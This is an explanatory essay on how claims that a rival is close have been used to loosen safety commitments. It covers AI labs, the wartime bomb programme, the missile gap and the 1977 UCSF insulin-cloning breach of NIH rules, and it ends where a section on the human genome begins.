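# How claims that competitors are close have been used to loosen safety commitments

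## What it means to say that competitors are close

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, dropped a pledge to pause development if its models became far more capable than its safety work could handle, Semafor reported. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism.

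The founders of many organisations have set out to develop a powerful technology safely, or for the benefit of the public, and promised, for example, to publish their results or to hold back a product until it passed certain tests. Later they loosened the promise and cited a rival as the reason. Physicists on the wartime atomic bomb project, biologists trying to clone the gene for human insulin and the universities behind the online-course provider edX all had rivals they could cite before AI companies did.

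A *commitment* is a public or legally binding statement by an organisation that limits what it will do. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015, and its founding certificate contains a commitment to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, quotes this passage. The words "when applicable" give OpenAI considerable discretion. An *urgency claim* is the claim that a competitor is so close, or so far ahead, that keeping a commitment would mean sacrificing something more important. The *gap* is the time by which one developer trails another on a stated measure. For example, a rival can be two months behind at writing software and ten months behind in biology. *Mission drift* is an organisation's gradual departure from its founding purpose.

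Some commitments include an *escape clause*, a provision that lets an organisation relax the commitment if a stated condition holds, often one about competitors. Anthropic had language of this sort before 2026. Holden Karnofsky, the employee who led the rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that earlier versions included a warning of possible revisions if other developers did not adhere to similar commitments. When a lab invokes such a clause, outsiders can compare the facts with a condition the lab wrote down beforehand. Without a clause, the lab chooses the condition at the same time as it judges whether the condition holds.

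### Four kinds of change

Organisations have used urgency claims to justify commercialisation, secrecy, governance changes and weaker safety standards. These measures do different kinds of damage if the claim turns out to be wrong.

When a lab commercialises, it takes on investors with a claim on its future profits. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of OpenAI, which changed from a pure nonprofit to a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 because it needed capital to keep up with better-funded rivals. The new structure limits investors' returns. A lab cannot easily take back the shares it has sold, even if the rival it was trying to keep up with later collapses.

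Secrecy is easier to reverse, at least in principle. A lab that stops publishing because a competitor might copy its work can start again later. Until it does, outsiders lose much of the evidence they would need to measure the gap between competitors, so the claim used to justify the secrecy becomes harder to check. A change of governance also affects how such claims are evaluated. If a nonprofit board hands authority to directors who answer to investors, arguing that investors will not otherwise fund the race, those directors will evaluate the next claim of urgency in the board's place.

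Weaker safety standards include shorter tests, higher thresholds for what counts as dangerous, and abandoned promises to pause. Although a lab can restore a test period in a day, it cannot undo harm from a model it released too early, and much of that harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision.

Politicians use the same reasoning against rules that governments might impose. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes US senator Ted Cruz: "The way to beat China in the AI race is to outrace them". Cruz was opposing a restriction on others and had made no promise of his own. An organisation that loosens its own commitment has more to explain, since it presumably knew it had rivals when it made the promise.

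### Five steps in the argument

"A competitor is close" does not by itself justify anything. To get from there to a broken commitment, a speaker needs five separate assertions:

1. The rival is close, or already ahead.
2. The rival would do worse with the technology.
3. Keeping the commitment would cost the organisation its lead, or its chance of catching up.
4. Losing the lead would harm the mission, and not just the organisation.
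5. The proposed change is the smallest that would help.

Speakers tend to state the first and leave listeners to fill in the rest. Kaplan's phrase about competitors "blazing ahead" concerns only the first.

Calder is an invented lab whose founders wanted powerful AI to benefit the public. It has promised to test every new model for 90 days before release. Its rival, Vantry, tests for 60 days. Calder's chief executive tells the board that Vantry is two months behind and proposes cutting Calder's tests to 30 days.

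The estimate that Vantry trails Calder by two months comes from exam questions on which every good model now scores near the maximum, so the test barely separates them. On long software tasks, which Calder's customers pay for, Vantry trails by eight months. Both figures are accurate, and the board has to decide which is relevant to the lead it wants to protect.

**Would Vantry do worse with the technology?** Calder's staff distrust Vantry, which publishes little about its safeguards. But Vantry tests for 60 days and Calder is proposing 30, so on this point at least, Vantry would become the more careful company. This would weaken Calder's case for wanting to win, because Calder would be dropping the practice that set it apart.

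A company can keep its safety commitment and still release first, even when a rival is close. Suppose Vantry finishes training an equally capable model *g* months after Calder does. Calder releases its model three months after its training ends, and Vantry releases its own two months after its training ends, so Calder reaches the market *g* + 2 − 3, or *g* − 1, months earlier. With a gap of eight months, Calder is seven months ahead. With a gap of two months, the figure that favours the chief executive, it is still one month ahead. Waiting the full 90 days would lose Calder first place only if the gap were shorter than a month.

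The chief executive could reasonably reply that the delay carries over if the engineers who test one model must also train the next. Calder would then lose a month to Vantry with each generation, and a two-month lead would be gone after two. Whether that happens depends on Calder's staffing, which the board could look into.

**Would losing the lead harm the mission?** The chief executive says that whoever releases first sets the terms for everyone else. That might be true if, for example, hospitals were about to sign ten-year contracts with the first supplier, or if the technology gave its first owner a power that nobody could later contest. If customers switch suppliers within weeks, coming second would reduce Calder's income and prestige but leave its safety research much as it was. People who believe in their organisation can easily miss the difference between harm to the organisation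 and harm to its mission, because "we should win" and "the public needs us to win" feel alike to them.

Even if the rest of the argument is right, a permanent cut to 30 days of testing goes well past what it supports, because smaller changes would help. Testing for 60 days would put Calder level with Vantry. Calder could also hire more testers, make the exception for one model only, or ask Vantry to agree on a common period.

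The uncertainty also compounds. A board that thought each of the five steps 80 per cent likely, given that the earlier ones held, should give the whole argument a probability of 0.8⁵, or about one in three. It may still decide to act if the stakes are high enough, but it ought to say that it is acting on a one-in-three chance. Some urgency claims are explicitly forecasts. Anthropic, for example, conceded in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

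### Why people accept the claim

People usually resist this argument less than they should, given its five weak points. Two bodies of scholarship help explain why, one on pressures inside the organisation and the other on what happens when a leader declares a threat.

The first is research on *hybrid organisations*, which combine a charitable purpose with a business. *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) distinguishes two types. In a differentiated hybrid, one activity earns the money and another serves the mission, as when a charity runs a shop to pay for a clinic. In an integrated hybrid, a single activity does both. *Purpose, Commitment and Coordination Around Small Wins* (Wolf and Mair, 2019) gives the example of the Quinoa school in Berlin, where better-off families pay fees and poorer ones do not. The school risks ending up with far more fee-paying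 pupils than its founders intended, without anyone deciding to abandon the poorer children. An AI lab that sells the models it was founded to make safe resembles the integrated type, because every release both brings in revenue and tests whether the lab is keeping to its mission.

Wolf and Mair describe three kinds of cause for drift. Members of a hybrid organisation answer to both commercial and charitable norms, and over time they may come to favour one set. Growth or restructuring can upset a balance that held when the organisation was small. An organisation that relies heavily on one kind of funder also tends to shift towards that funder's priorities. This last cause stems from unequal bargaining power, since dissatisfied investors can leave and beneficiaries usually cannot. When the intended beneficiary is humanity as a whole, it has no funding to withdraw and no say in the organisation's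 decisions.

Most of this research concerns schools, sellers of solar power and firms that employ disabled people, so extending it to companies that raise billions is an analogy, though others have found it useful. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Strengthening Hybrid Board Governance* treats OpenAI as a hybrid, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* extends the theory to OpenAI and Anthropic. The latter chapter argues that both companies shielded their boards from ordinary shareholders but gave employees and suppliers large stakes in future profits, and that these "superstakeholders" push towards profit just as shareholders would. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave in large numbers for Microsoft, a major investor, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who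 had dismissed him were leaving.

These scholars' work suggests why managers would welcome a claim of urgency, though none of them set out to explain such claims. A manager whose funders want faster growth faces an uncomfortable choice between the funders and the mission. If the manager comes to believe that a worse rival is about to win, that choice disappears, because the mission now seems to require faster growth too.

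*Anchors Aweigh*, an article on organisations and their audiences, defines mission drift differently, as a break that audiences perceive between an organisation's image and its actions. By that definition, a lab has not drifted if its audience believes what it says about its rival, no matter what the lab has given up. Measuring drift against the lab's founding purpose avoids this result.

*Securitisation theory*, the second body of work, comes from the study of international relations. In *Security* (1998), Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde asked how leaders turn an issue into a matter of survival. Their answer relies on the idea of a speech act, an utterance that does something, as a promise does. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a speaker with authority declares that something with a claim to survive, such as a state, faces an existential threat. If the relevant audience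 agrees, the speaker gains permission for emergency measures outside the ordinary rules. If it does not, the speaker has made only a "securitising move". The size of a danger does not determine whether it is treated as a matter of survival. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, yet only terrorism has led governments to suspend civil rights.

Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), wrote that a state which names a security problem "can claim a special right", and that those in power can easily use this for their own ends. He explained that the move is so effective because a threat to survival comes before every other question, since none of the others matter if the state falls. In a laboratory, the chief executive is the speaker, the rival is the threat, the thing to be saved may be the mission, the nation or humanity, and the emergency measure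 is breaking the commitment. A director who then asks for 60 days of testing instead of 30 sounds like someone quibbling over a detail when survival is at stake.

Scholars have criticised the theory for saying too little about the audience. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field, distinguishes moral support from a formal mandate. In 2003, for example, Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public to support the invasion of Iraq, but Parliament voted for it. Similarly, a lab's board can give a formal mandate while its staff withhold moral support, and the OpenAI episode suggests that the staff may matter more. The theory also fits companies imperfectly, because it was developed for states with emergency powers, whereas a company that relaxes a voluntary promise may break no law.

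Securitisation theorists study how a threat comes to be accepted and leave aside whether it is real, so calling an urgency claim a securitising move does not refute it. Some critics of the theory argue that the climate crisis is dire enough to deserve emergency treatment, and a dangerous rival might deserve it too.

### When every motive points the same way

Calder's chief executive has other reasons to want shorter tests. Revenue would arrive two months sooner, the staff's shares would probably rise in value, and the chief executive would go on running the leading lab in the field. These reasons would apply even if Vantry did not exist.

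Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, find a related conflict built into OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company raises billions from investors who want a profit, but lets self-appointed individuals decide how much of that profit to give up for humanity's sake. Investors therefore stand to gain or lose money from the decision, and the people who make it have an interest in keeping their authority.

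Money, control and ambition can thus lead a lab to loosen a commitment just as urgency can, and an observer cannot tell from the act alone which was the reason. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, a commentary on OpenAI, interprets changes at the company as a sign that it now ranks profit above safety. That may well be right, but executives who sincerely feared falling behind could have made the same changes.

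An executive's motive for saying a rival is close doesn't determine whether the claim is true. A self-interested executive can be right, and a sincere one can be badly wrong, as people relying on rumour and partial intelligence often are. The claim's truth depends on what the rival had built at the time. Evidence about motive comes from private records and, more rarely, from situations in which urgency and revenue would lead a lab to act differently. If Vantry falls a year behind, a lab that cut its tests out of urgency has a strong reason to go back to 90 days, but a lab that cut them for revenue does not.

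## 1939–1961: the German bomb and the missile gap

American and British scientists worked on an atomic bomb because they thought Germany might have one first, but Germany turned out to have no bomb. In the late 1950s, American officials hurried to build long-range missiles because their intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds. It turned out to have only a few. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) presents the two episodes as a warning to people who work on AI.

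### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi persecution, had worked since 1933 on the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. In January 1939, in New York, he learned that scientists in Germany had split uranium. He now thought a bomb was possible, and he did not want German physicists to learn how to make one from American journals. According to Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), when Szilard asked his colleagues to stop publishing, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down something he thought would probably never happen and Szilard by assuming that it would.

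Openness was a custom, not a commitment, but Fermi considered it basic to scientific morality. He agreed to go along with the majority only in March, after German troops had marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled a plan to the group around Frédéric Joliot in Paris. Physicists would send papers to the journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support.

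Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy in principle, and his team expected copies to reach Germany anyway. If other physicists broke the pact, the French might also lose the credit for their discoveries, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. They believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the same problem, as Fermi had suggested to Joliot in February. Weart found that only one other group, at Columbia, had been carrying out a similar experiment, and that group was now offering to wait.

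In April 1939, French physicists published an estimate that each split atom releases three or four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was feasible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both governments began supporting research.

Secrecy came to the United States a year later, in stages. Fermi had measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which determines whether it can be used in a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, persuaded him to do so. German scientists later got the same measurement wrong, abandoned carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, of which they never had enough. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a discovery that was a step toward plutonium, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University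 of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks this committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government participation.

Withholding the carbon figure may well have slowed Germany. But German scientists had also stopped publishing on fission when war broke out, so the Americans had to guess how far the Germans had got.

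### What the Allies learned about Germany

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory of the American bomb programme, warned that if the Germans knew what his side knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bombs were due. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. He had assumed that the Germans were as clever and well informed as his colleagues.

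The Germans understood the physics, but they judged that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. The Americans moved from research to production at about the time the Germans decided against doing so. Wellerstein considers Compton's fear of a German bomb genuine, though it also served Compton's aim of speeding up the American programme.

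By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress. Its officers could account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, and saw no sign of industrial construction on the necessary scale. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely, but wrote in January 1944 that as long as doubts remained, "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress in February that the country was probably in a race. When he spoke to some of the same people in June, he described the race in the past tense.

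The best evidence came from Alsos, a mission of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the advancing armies to seize German laboratories, documents and physicists. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time. He reported this to Groves, who seems to have kept some doubts until the following spring. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* repeats Goudsmit's later description of the papers from Strasbourg as "irrefutable documentary evidence", but according to Wellerstein, he was less sure at the time and wanted confirmation. Groves's caution was understandable in wartime, but little short of a German surrender could have removed his doubts.

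Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, decided to leave once it was evident that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. In *Rotblat Account*, a memoir he wrote forty years later, he recalls that "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". Security officers produced a dossier accusing him of spying. Their chief conceded that it was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944, officially because he was worried about his wife in Poland. The secrecy that physicists had adopted to keep facts from Germany also prevented his colleagues from learning why he left.

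No other scientist left Los Alamos on these grounds. Rotblat gathered from conversations before he announced his departure, and from others much later, that the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some colleagues thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He believed that most were content to leave such questions to somebody else.

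The official purpose had begun to shift well before Alsos reported. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief scientific adviser, told the president in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would change if they were considering Japan rather than Germany as the target. Rotblat remembered Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, although Rotblat is the only witness cited for this. Ending the war with Japan was a serious reason to continue, but it was not what had brought many of the scientists to Los Alamos, and nobody thought Japan was close to a bomb.

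### The missile gap

The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, fifteen months before the United States did. The Soviet lead in testing was real, but the "missile gap" that American officials feared was in the number of missiles ready to fire, since a large enough Soviet force could have destroyed most US bombers on the ground. The United States had made no promise to limit its own missiles, so the claim did not loosen any commitment, but declassified documents show how it developed almost month by month.

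US agencies pooled their views in National Intelligence Estimates and recorded their disagreements in footnotes. An August 1958 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (since published by the State Department), judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. The agencies added that they had picked these numbers arbitrarily to give some measure of Soviet capacity, not to estimate actual stockpiles. A CIA paper from November 1958 described the threat up to then as "largely psychological in nature".

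By 1960 the agencies were forecasting actual forces. The table shows their estimates of how many launchers the Soviet Union would have, or had, in 1961.

| Date of estimate | Main figure | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | about 140 | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 (CIA) | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "no more than a few" | at least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | no dissent | about 50 |

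*Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (February 1960) reported that the agencies saw no sign of a Soviet crash programme and that all thought a force above 200 unlikely. The August figures appear in the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The estimates differed even more for later years. For mid-1963, the Army and Navy expected 200 launchers, the CIA 400 and the Air Force 700.

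In June 1961 the agencies settled on 50–100 in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), although they still could not confirm a single launch site outside the Soviet test range and relied partly on their "sense of the tempo of the program". Corona reconnaissance satellites had begun to photograph Soviet territory the year before, but the early ones were unreliable, as Gresham notes for Warfare History Network. By September the agencies had good coverage of more than half the areas where missiles were most likely to be. In *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) they cut the figure to 10–25, about a tenth of their forecast from nineteen months earlier.

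A year before, the Army's intelligence chief had objected to this reasoning in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. He argued that the failure to find missiles was itself evidence, and that dismissing it as insufficient had led his colleagues to "unrealistic over-estimation". Groves had taken the opposite view of Germany. Which argument is better depends on how thorough the search was. If a country has ten launch sites scattered at random, a search of 5 per cent of the likely ground would miss all ten about 60 per cent of the time, so finding nothing would mean little. A search of half the ground would miss all ten only about once in a thousand tries.

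The Air Force, which ran the bomber force and the ICBM programme, gained most obviously from high estimates of Soviet missiles. Its intelligence chief reasoned largely from motive: Soviet leaders wanted military superiority, so they must be building the missiles to get it. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so their low estimates also served their interests, though those estimates came closest to the truth. Some outside advisers also had a stake. According to a CIA history (1975), the panel that the agency's director consulted on Soviet ICBMs included an executive of Hughes Aircraft and officers in charge of American missile programmes.

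Soviet leaders had their own reasons to encourage the error. Cabell (1961), then acting director of the CIA, wrote in a memorandum for President Kennedy (*Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*) that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". Something similar had happened with bombers. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten aircraft seem to have flown past repeatedly in different formations at a 1955 Moscow air show, and American analysts concluded that up to forty might exist.

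Daniel Ellsberg was then a young analyst at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, and he believed completely in the missile gap. He and a colleague did not join RAND's generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect. In the memoir that Belfield quotes, Ellsberg recalls learning in 1961 that the Soviet Union had "exactly four" ICBMs, at Plesetsk, while the United States had about forty.

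Belfield's ratio of ten to one is higher than the declassified figures support, since forty American missiles against 10–25 Soviet launchers is a ratio of between 1.6 and 4 to one. The most likely explanation is that four was the number of launchers analysts had located, while the official range allowed for others they had missed. Belfield also dates the correction to the June estimate, even though that estimate still gave 50–100.

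Ellsberg concluded from the small number of Soviet missiles that the Soviet leaders could not have been bent on world conquest as Hitler was. They had passed up their only chance, he reasoned, to build a force that could disarm the United States. The intelligence agencies attributed the small number to the first Soviet missile being too cumbersome to deploy widely, and they still expected several hundred of its successors.

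### Belfield's warning

Belfield fears that well-meaning AI researchers will convince themselves that a dangerous opponent might be first to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They might then back a national sprint on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which at its peak took 0.4 per cent of US GDP, or about $84 billion a year in today's terms. (Sam Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in 2015.) Belfield argues that nobody should support such a sprint unless they are highly confident that a rival is sprinting too. He also advises researchers to be wary of demands for secrecy and to remember that no sprint can succeed without their help.

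One reader objected that Belfield had chosen two cases that suited his argument. The essay itself mentions the opposite mistake. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years after the war. Belfield replied that he had meant to tell a cautionary tale, not to show which error is more common.

Another reader suspected that this judgement relied on hindsight. In 1939 German scientists had just split uranium, Germany was invading its neighbours, and nobody outside could see what its physicists were doing. Even a modest chance that Hitler would be the only leader with an atomic bomb was a strong reason to start work. Belfield agrees that the scientists who urged this were "arguably right, ex ante", given what they knew at the time. That is hard to reconcile with his own rule, because nobody in 1939 could have been highly confident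 that Germany was sprinting. A rule that required less evidence to start research, and more for each expansion, would fit the case better. Szilard met that standard in 1939. Compton's warning in 1942 needed intelligence about Germany that he did not have, and by late 1944 the German threat could no longer justify the work.

Belfield also describes a case in which a state did break a legally binding commitment. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because its leaders assumed that the United States would cheat, although President Nixon had ended the American programme. Belfield thinks the Soviet programme kept growing because a large military and industrial lobby had come to depend on it. He suggests that similar pressures help explain why the Americans kept building after they learned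 the truth about Germany in 1944 and about Soviet missiles in 1961.

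## 1976–2021: cloned insulin, the human genome and edX

The rivals in the next three cases were real, whereas Germany had no bomb and the Soviet Union had few missiles. Biologists in San Francisco were racing a group at Harvard to clone the insulin gene. A new company aimed to finish sequencing the human genome years ahead of a public project's schedule. The nonprofit course platform edX competed with a company that could raise far more money. The commitments at stake were a laboratory safety rule, a promise to release data and a nonprofit's legal form.

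### The race to clone insulin

A biologist clones a gene by splicing a copy of it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and putting the plasmid into bacteria, which copy the gene each time they divide. When this became possible in the early 1970s, some biologists worried that bacteria from the human gut might acquire genes that cause cancer or antibiotic resistance. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and several colleagues called for a voluntary halt to the riskiest experiments. The following February, biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to agree on precautions. On the day the meeting ended, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, adopted their draft statement as interim rules for NIH-funded work. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the US bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan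 found no known violation of the halt.

The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. They specified the kind of laboratory each experiment needed and the plasmids scientists could use. Nobody could use a new plasmid until the advisory committee had approved it and the NIH director had then certified it. Universities that took NIH money for this research, including the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), had to follow the rules.

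Commercial interests were already present in November 1974, when Stanford applied for a patent on Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer's gene-splicing method, a few months after the two had signed the call for a halt. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Cohen told critics that the patent would help safety because Stanford would require companies that licensed the method to follow the NIH guidelines. Yi sees little evidence that this worked.

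Insulin was an obvious target because diabetics were injecting insulin from animals, which often caused allergic reactions, and bacteria carrying the human gene might produce human insulin instead. At UCSF, the laboratories of William Rutter and Howard Goodman worked together, starting with the rat gene. Walter Gilbert's laboratory at Harvard was trying to do the same. Boyer, also at UCSF, had founded Genentech in April 1976 and wanted to make human insulin too. Cook-Deegan contrasts the "day-by-day, hour-by-hour competition" among these groups with the NIH committee's quarterly meetings.

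By January 1977 the NIH had certified only two plasmids for experiments with mammalian DNA. The UCSF team had failed with one of them and was waiting for a better plasmid, pBR322, which Boyer's laboratory had built. The committee provisionally approved pBR322 at its meeting on 15–17 January but wanted more safety data before the director certified it. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher in Goodman's laboratory, heard the news by telephone and told Rutter that he planned to go ahead. Rutter agreed without checking, and Ullrich began cloning.

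On 4 February the researchers learned at a laboratory meeting that the director had not certified pBR322. They stopped making new clones but kept growing and examining the ones they had. On 1 March an NIH official told Goodman at a conference in Utah that nobody was yet allowed to use the plasmid. The next day the team confirmed that one of its clones contained the rat insulin gene.

In mid-March Rutter called DeWitt Stetten, the NIH's deputy director for science. Rutter later testified that he spoke so as "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". They agreed that the team would destroy the clones, and according to the university, Ullrich did so on 19 March. The NIH certified another plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April. The team began experiments with it on 23 April and sent a paper to *Science* on 9 May. Two weeks later, Rutter and Goodman announced their success at a press conference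 and did not mention pBR322.

### "Approved" but not "certified"

UCSF never argued that it had to break the rule because Harvard was close. Ullrich said he had made a mistake. He testified that he had waited for approval before starting and "was not aware of the bureaucratic procedure" that came after it (*Transcript of Proceedings at Trial*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana, 1995). His account is plausible. Peter Seeburg, another UCSF researcher, used the same plasmid to clone rat growth hormone, apparently under the same misunderstanding. Universities often learned of certification decisions by telephone, and the responsible NIH office described itself as "desperately understaffed".

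The misunderstanding explains the team's work before 4 February but not its work afterwards. The university's safety committee reported that there was "no satisfactory explanation" for the later experiments. A lawyer read this passage to Ullrich the next day in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana. Ullrich said he did not recall offering the committee any explanation. He also did not recall learning about the plasmid's status in February.

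Ullrich was testifying because the University of California had sued the drug company Eli Lilly in 1990 over its patents on the insulin work. Lilly argued that the university had obtained one of them dishonestly. In December 1995 Judge Hugh Dillin ruled for Lilly in a decision that Cook-Deegan reprints. He found that the researchers had knowingly broken the guidelines after 4 February. They had destroyed the bacteria but kept the purified DNA, and Rutter and Goodman had exchanged registered letters in late March recording the decision to keep it. Both men testified that they had destroyed the DNA too, but Dillin did not believe them.

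Dillin also found that the results in *Science* came from the forbidden plasmid, although the paper named pMB9. Gilbert, the team's old rival at Harvard, compared the published DNA fragments with the earlier laboratory records and testified that they matched. Even Ullrich and an expert for the university agreed that one of the matches was very unlikely to be chance. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, gives a kinder account, in which the team stopped the work once Rutter heard of the violation and published only the later results. Dillin's findings are better supported because they rest on notebooks and letters that came out in the lawsuit.

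Goodman's notes from March 1977 show that commercial interests were also involved. On 9 March, a week after the team confirmed its clone, he told Lilly that he had it. Three days later Genentech offered him shares, consulting work and money for salaries and supplies. On 15 March he noted a call in which he warned Genentech about the plasmid: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." In November, Rutter told a Senate subcommittee that commercial interests had not motivated the use of pBR322. Dillin concluded that Rutter had not been candid and that the team had kept using the results because of such interests.

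The team wanted scientific credit as well as money, and working fast improved its chances of getting both. Yi quotes an observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory during this period and reported that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

### What the breach cost

The chairman of UCSF's safety committee heard rumours of the violation from a technician in May 1977. The NIH office in charge of the guidelines learned of it only in September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, telephoned. Stetten had known for six months by then. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that after Wade's article appeared, scientists began asking how UCSF had worked so fast under strict rules when a Harvard group was taking "considerably longer". Everett Mendelsohn, a historian of science at Harvard, told the *Crimson* that preventing a similar breach at Harvard depended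 entirely on scientists regulating themselves.

The university and the NIH investigated and took no further action. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who openly called the dangers of the research imaginary, fared worse. An environmental group discovered that a form covering his experiments was missing from the NIH's files, and the NIH suspended his funding for this research for five months before investigators concluded that he had followed the safety rules throughout.

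Cook-Deegan suggests that the delay in disclosure may have affected national policy. In the spring of 1977 Congress was considering laws to control this research more tightly, and the NIH director was trying to keep the rules flexible. News that a leading laboratory had broken those rules might have strengthened the case for legislation. By the time the story came out, scientists increasingly thought the risks were low. The forbidden plasmid was safer than the one the team used next. Its designers had predicted this, but the confirming data arrived only in May 1977, three months after the team should have stopped.

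The courts imposed no lasting penalty for the breach either. Dillin had declared the patent unenforceable, partly because nobody could tell whether the university would have applied first if its scientists had obeyed "the rules to which its competitors were bound". In July 1997 an appeals court reversed him on this point. Lourie (1997), in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*, called the argument about who would have applied first "unfounded speculation" and held that a patent examiner would not have cared whether the scientists had followed NIH guidelines. The university still lost, because its patent claimed the human insulin gene but described only the rat's.

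### Could UCSF have waited?

Waiting for pMB9 would have delayed Ullrich by about three months, and Harvard's group was probably further behind than that. Forrest Fuller, the student in Gilbert's laboratory who was developing a way to make bacteria produce insulin, had to practise on another gene through 1977 because a colleague could not yet supply the rat insulin gene. The Harvard group succeeded in 1978. Producing the protein was harder than what UCSF had done, so the dates are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that UCSF could have obeyed the rule and still come first.

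In February 1977 this was less clear. Harvard was known to have a better source of insulin-making tissue, from rat tumours, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was just lifting a local ban on such experiments, so a UCSF researcher had good reason to worry. But Gilbert's Harvard laboratory had to follow the same NIH guidelines, so waiting would not have put UCSF under a stricter rule than its rival. The UCSF team could also save time legitimately by pressing the NIH for an earlier decision.

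The group that first produced human insulin got around the rules without breaking them. To clone natural human DNA, American researchers needed a laboratory with the highest level of containment, and the military owned most of these. Ullrich went to a Lilly site in France and Gilbert to Porton Down, a British military research centre. Boyer, who did not want to work in such a laboratory, had hired chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles to build the gene from scratch. The guidelines did not cover synthetic genes, so Genentech could work in a rented warehouse. One of the chemists, Arthur Riggs, later said that the controversy over safety "actually influenced a change in the plan". Genentech announced its success on 6 September 1978, according to *How to produce ‘marketable and profitable results for the company’*, a history of the drug interferon.

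Stern attributes Genentech's win mainly to focus, since the university laboratories also had students to train and wider scientific questions to answer. The synthetic method also helped, because Keiichi Itakura, Riggs's colleague, had cut the time needed to build a gene from years to weeks. Even so, the safety rules did not help a less careful competitor win, because they gave Boyer a reason to choose a method that raised fewer safety concerns and turned out to be faster.

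In a later case, a researcher did cite competitors openly. In 1979 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked the university's ethics board for permission to try gene therapy on patients. When the board wanted outside experts to review the plan, he resisted because he did not want rivals to learn his ideas. The board let him exclude direct competitors from the panel, and all four remaining experts still judged the experiment premature. In July 1980 he treated two patients abroad without waiting for the board's decision. He had to resign as department head and lost several grants. His worry about rivals justified keeping competitors off the panel, but did not justify avoiding review.

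### The human genome

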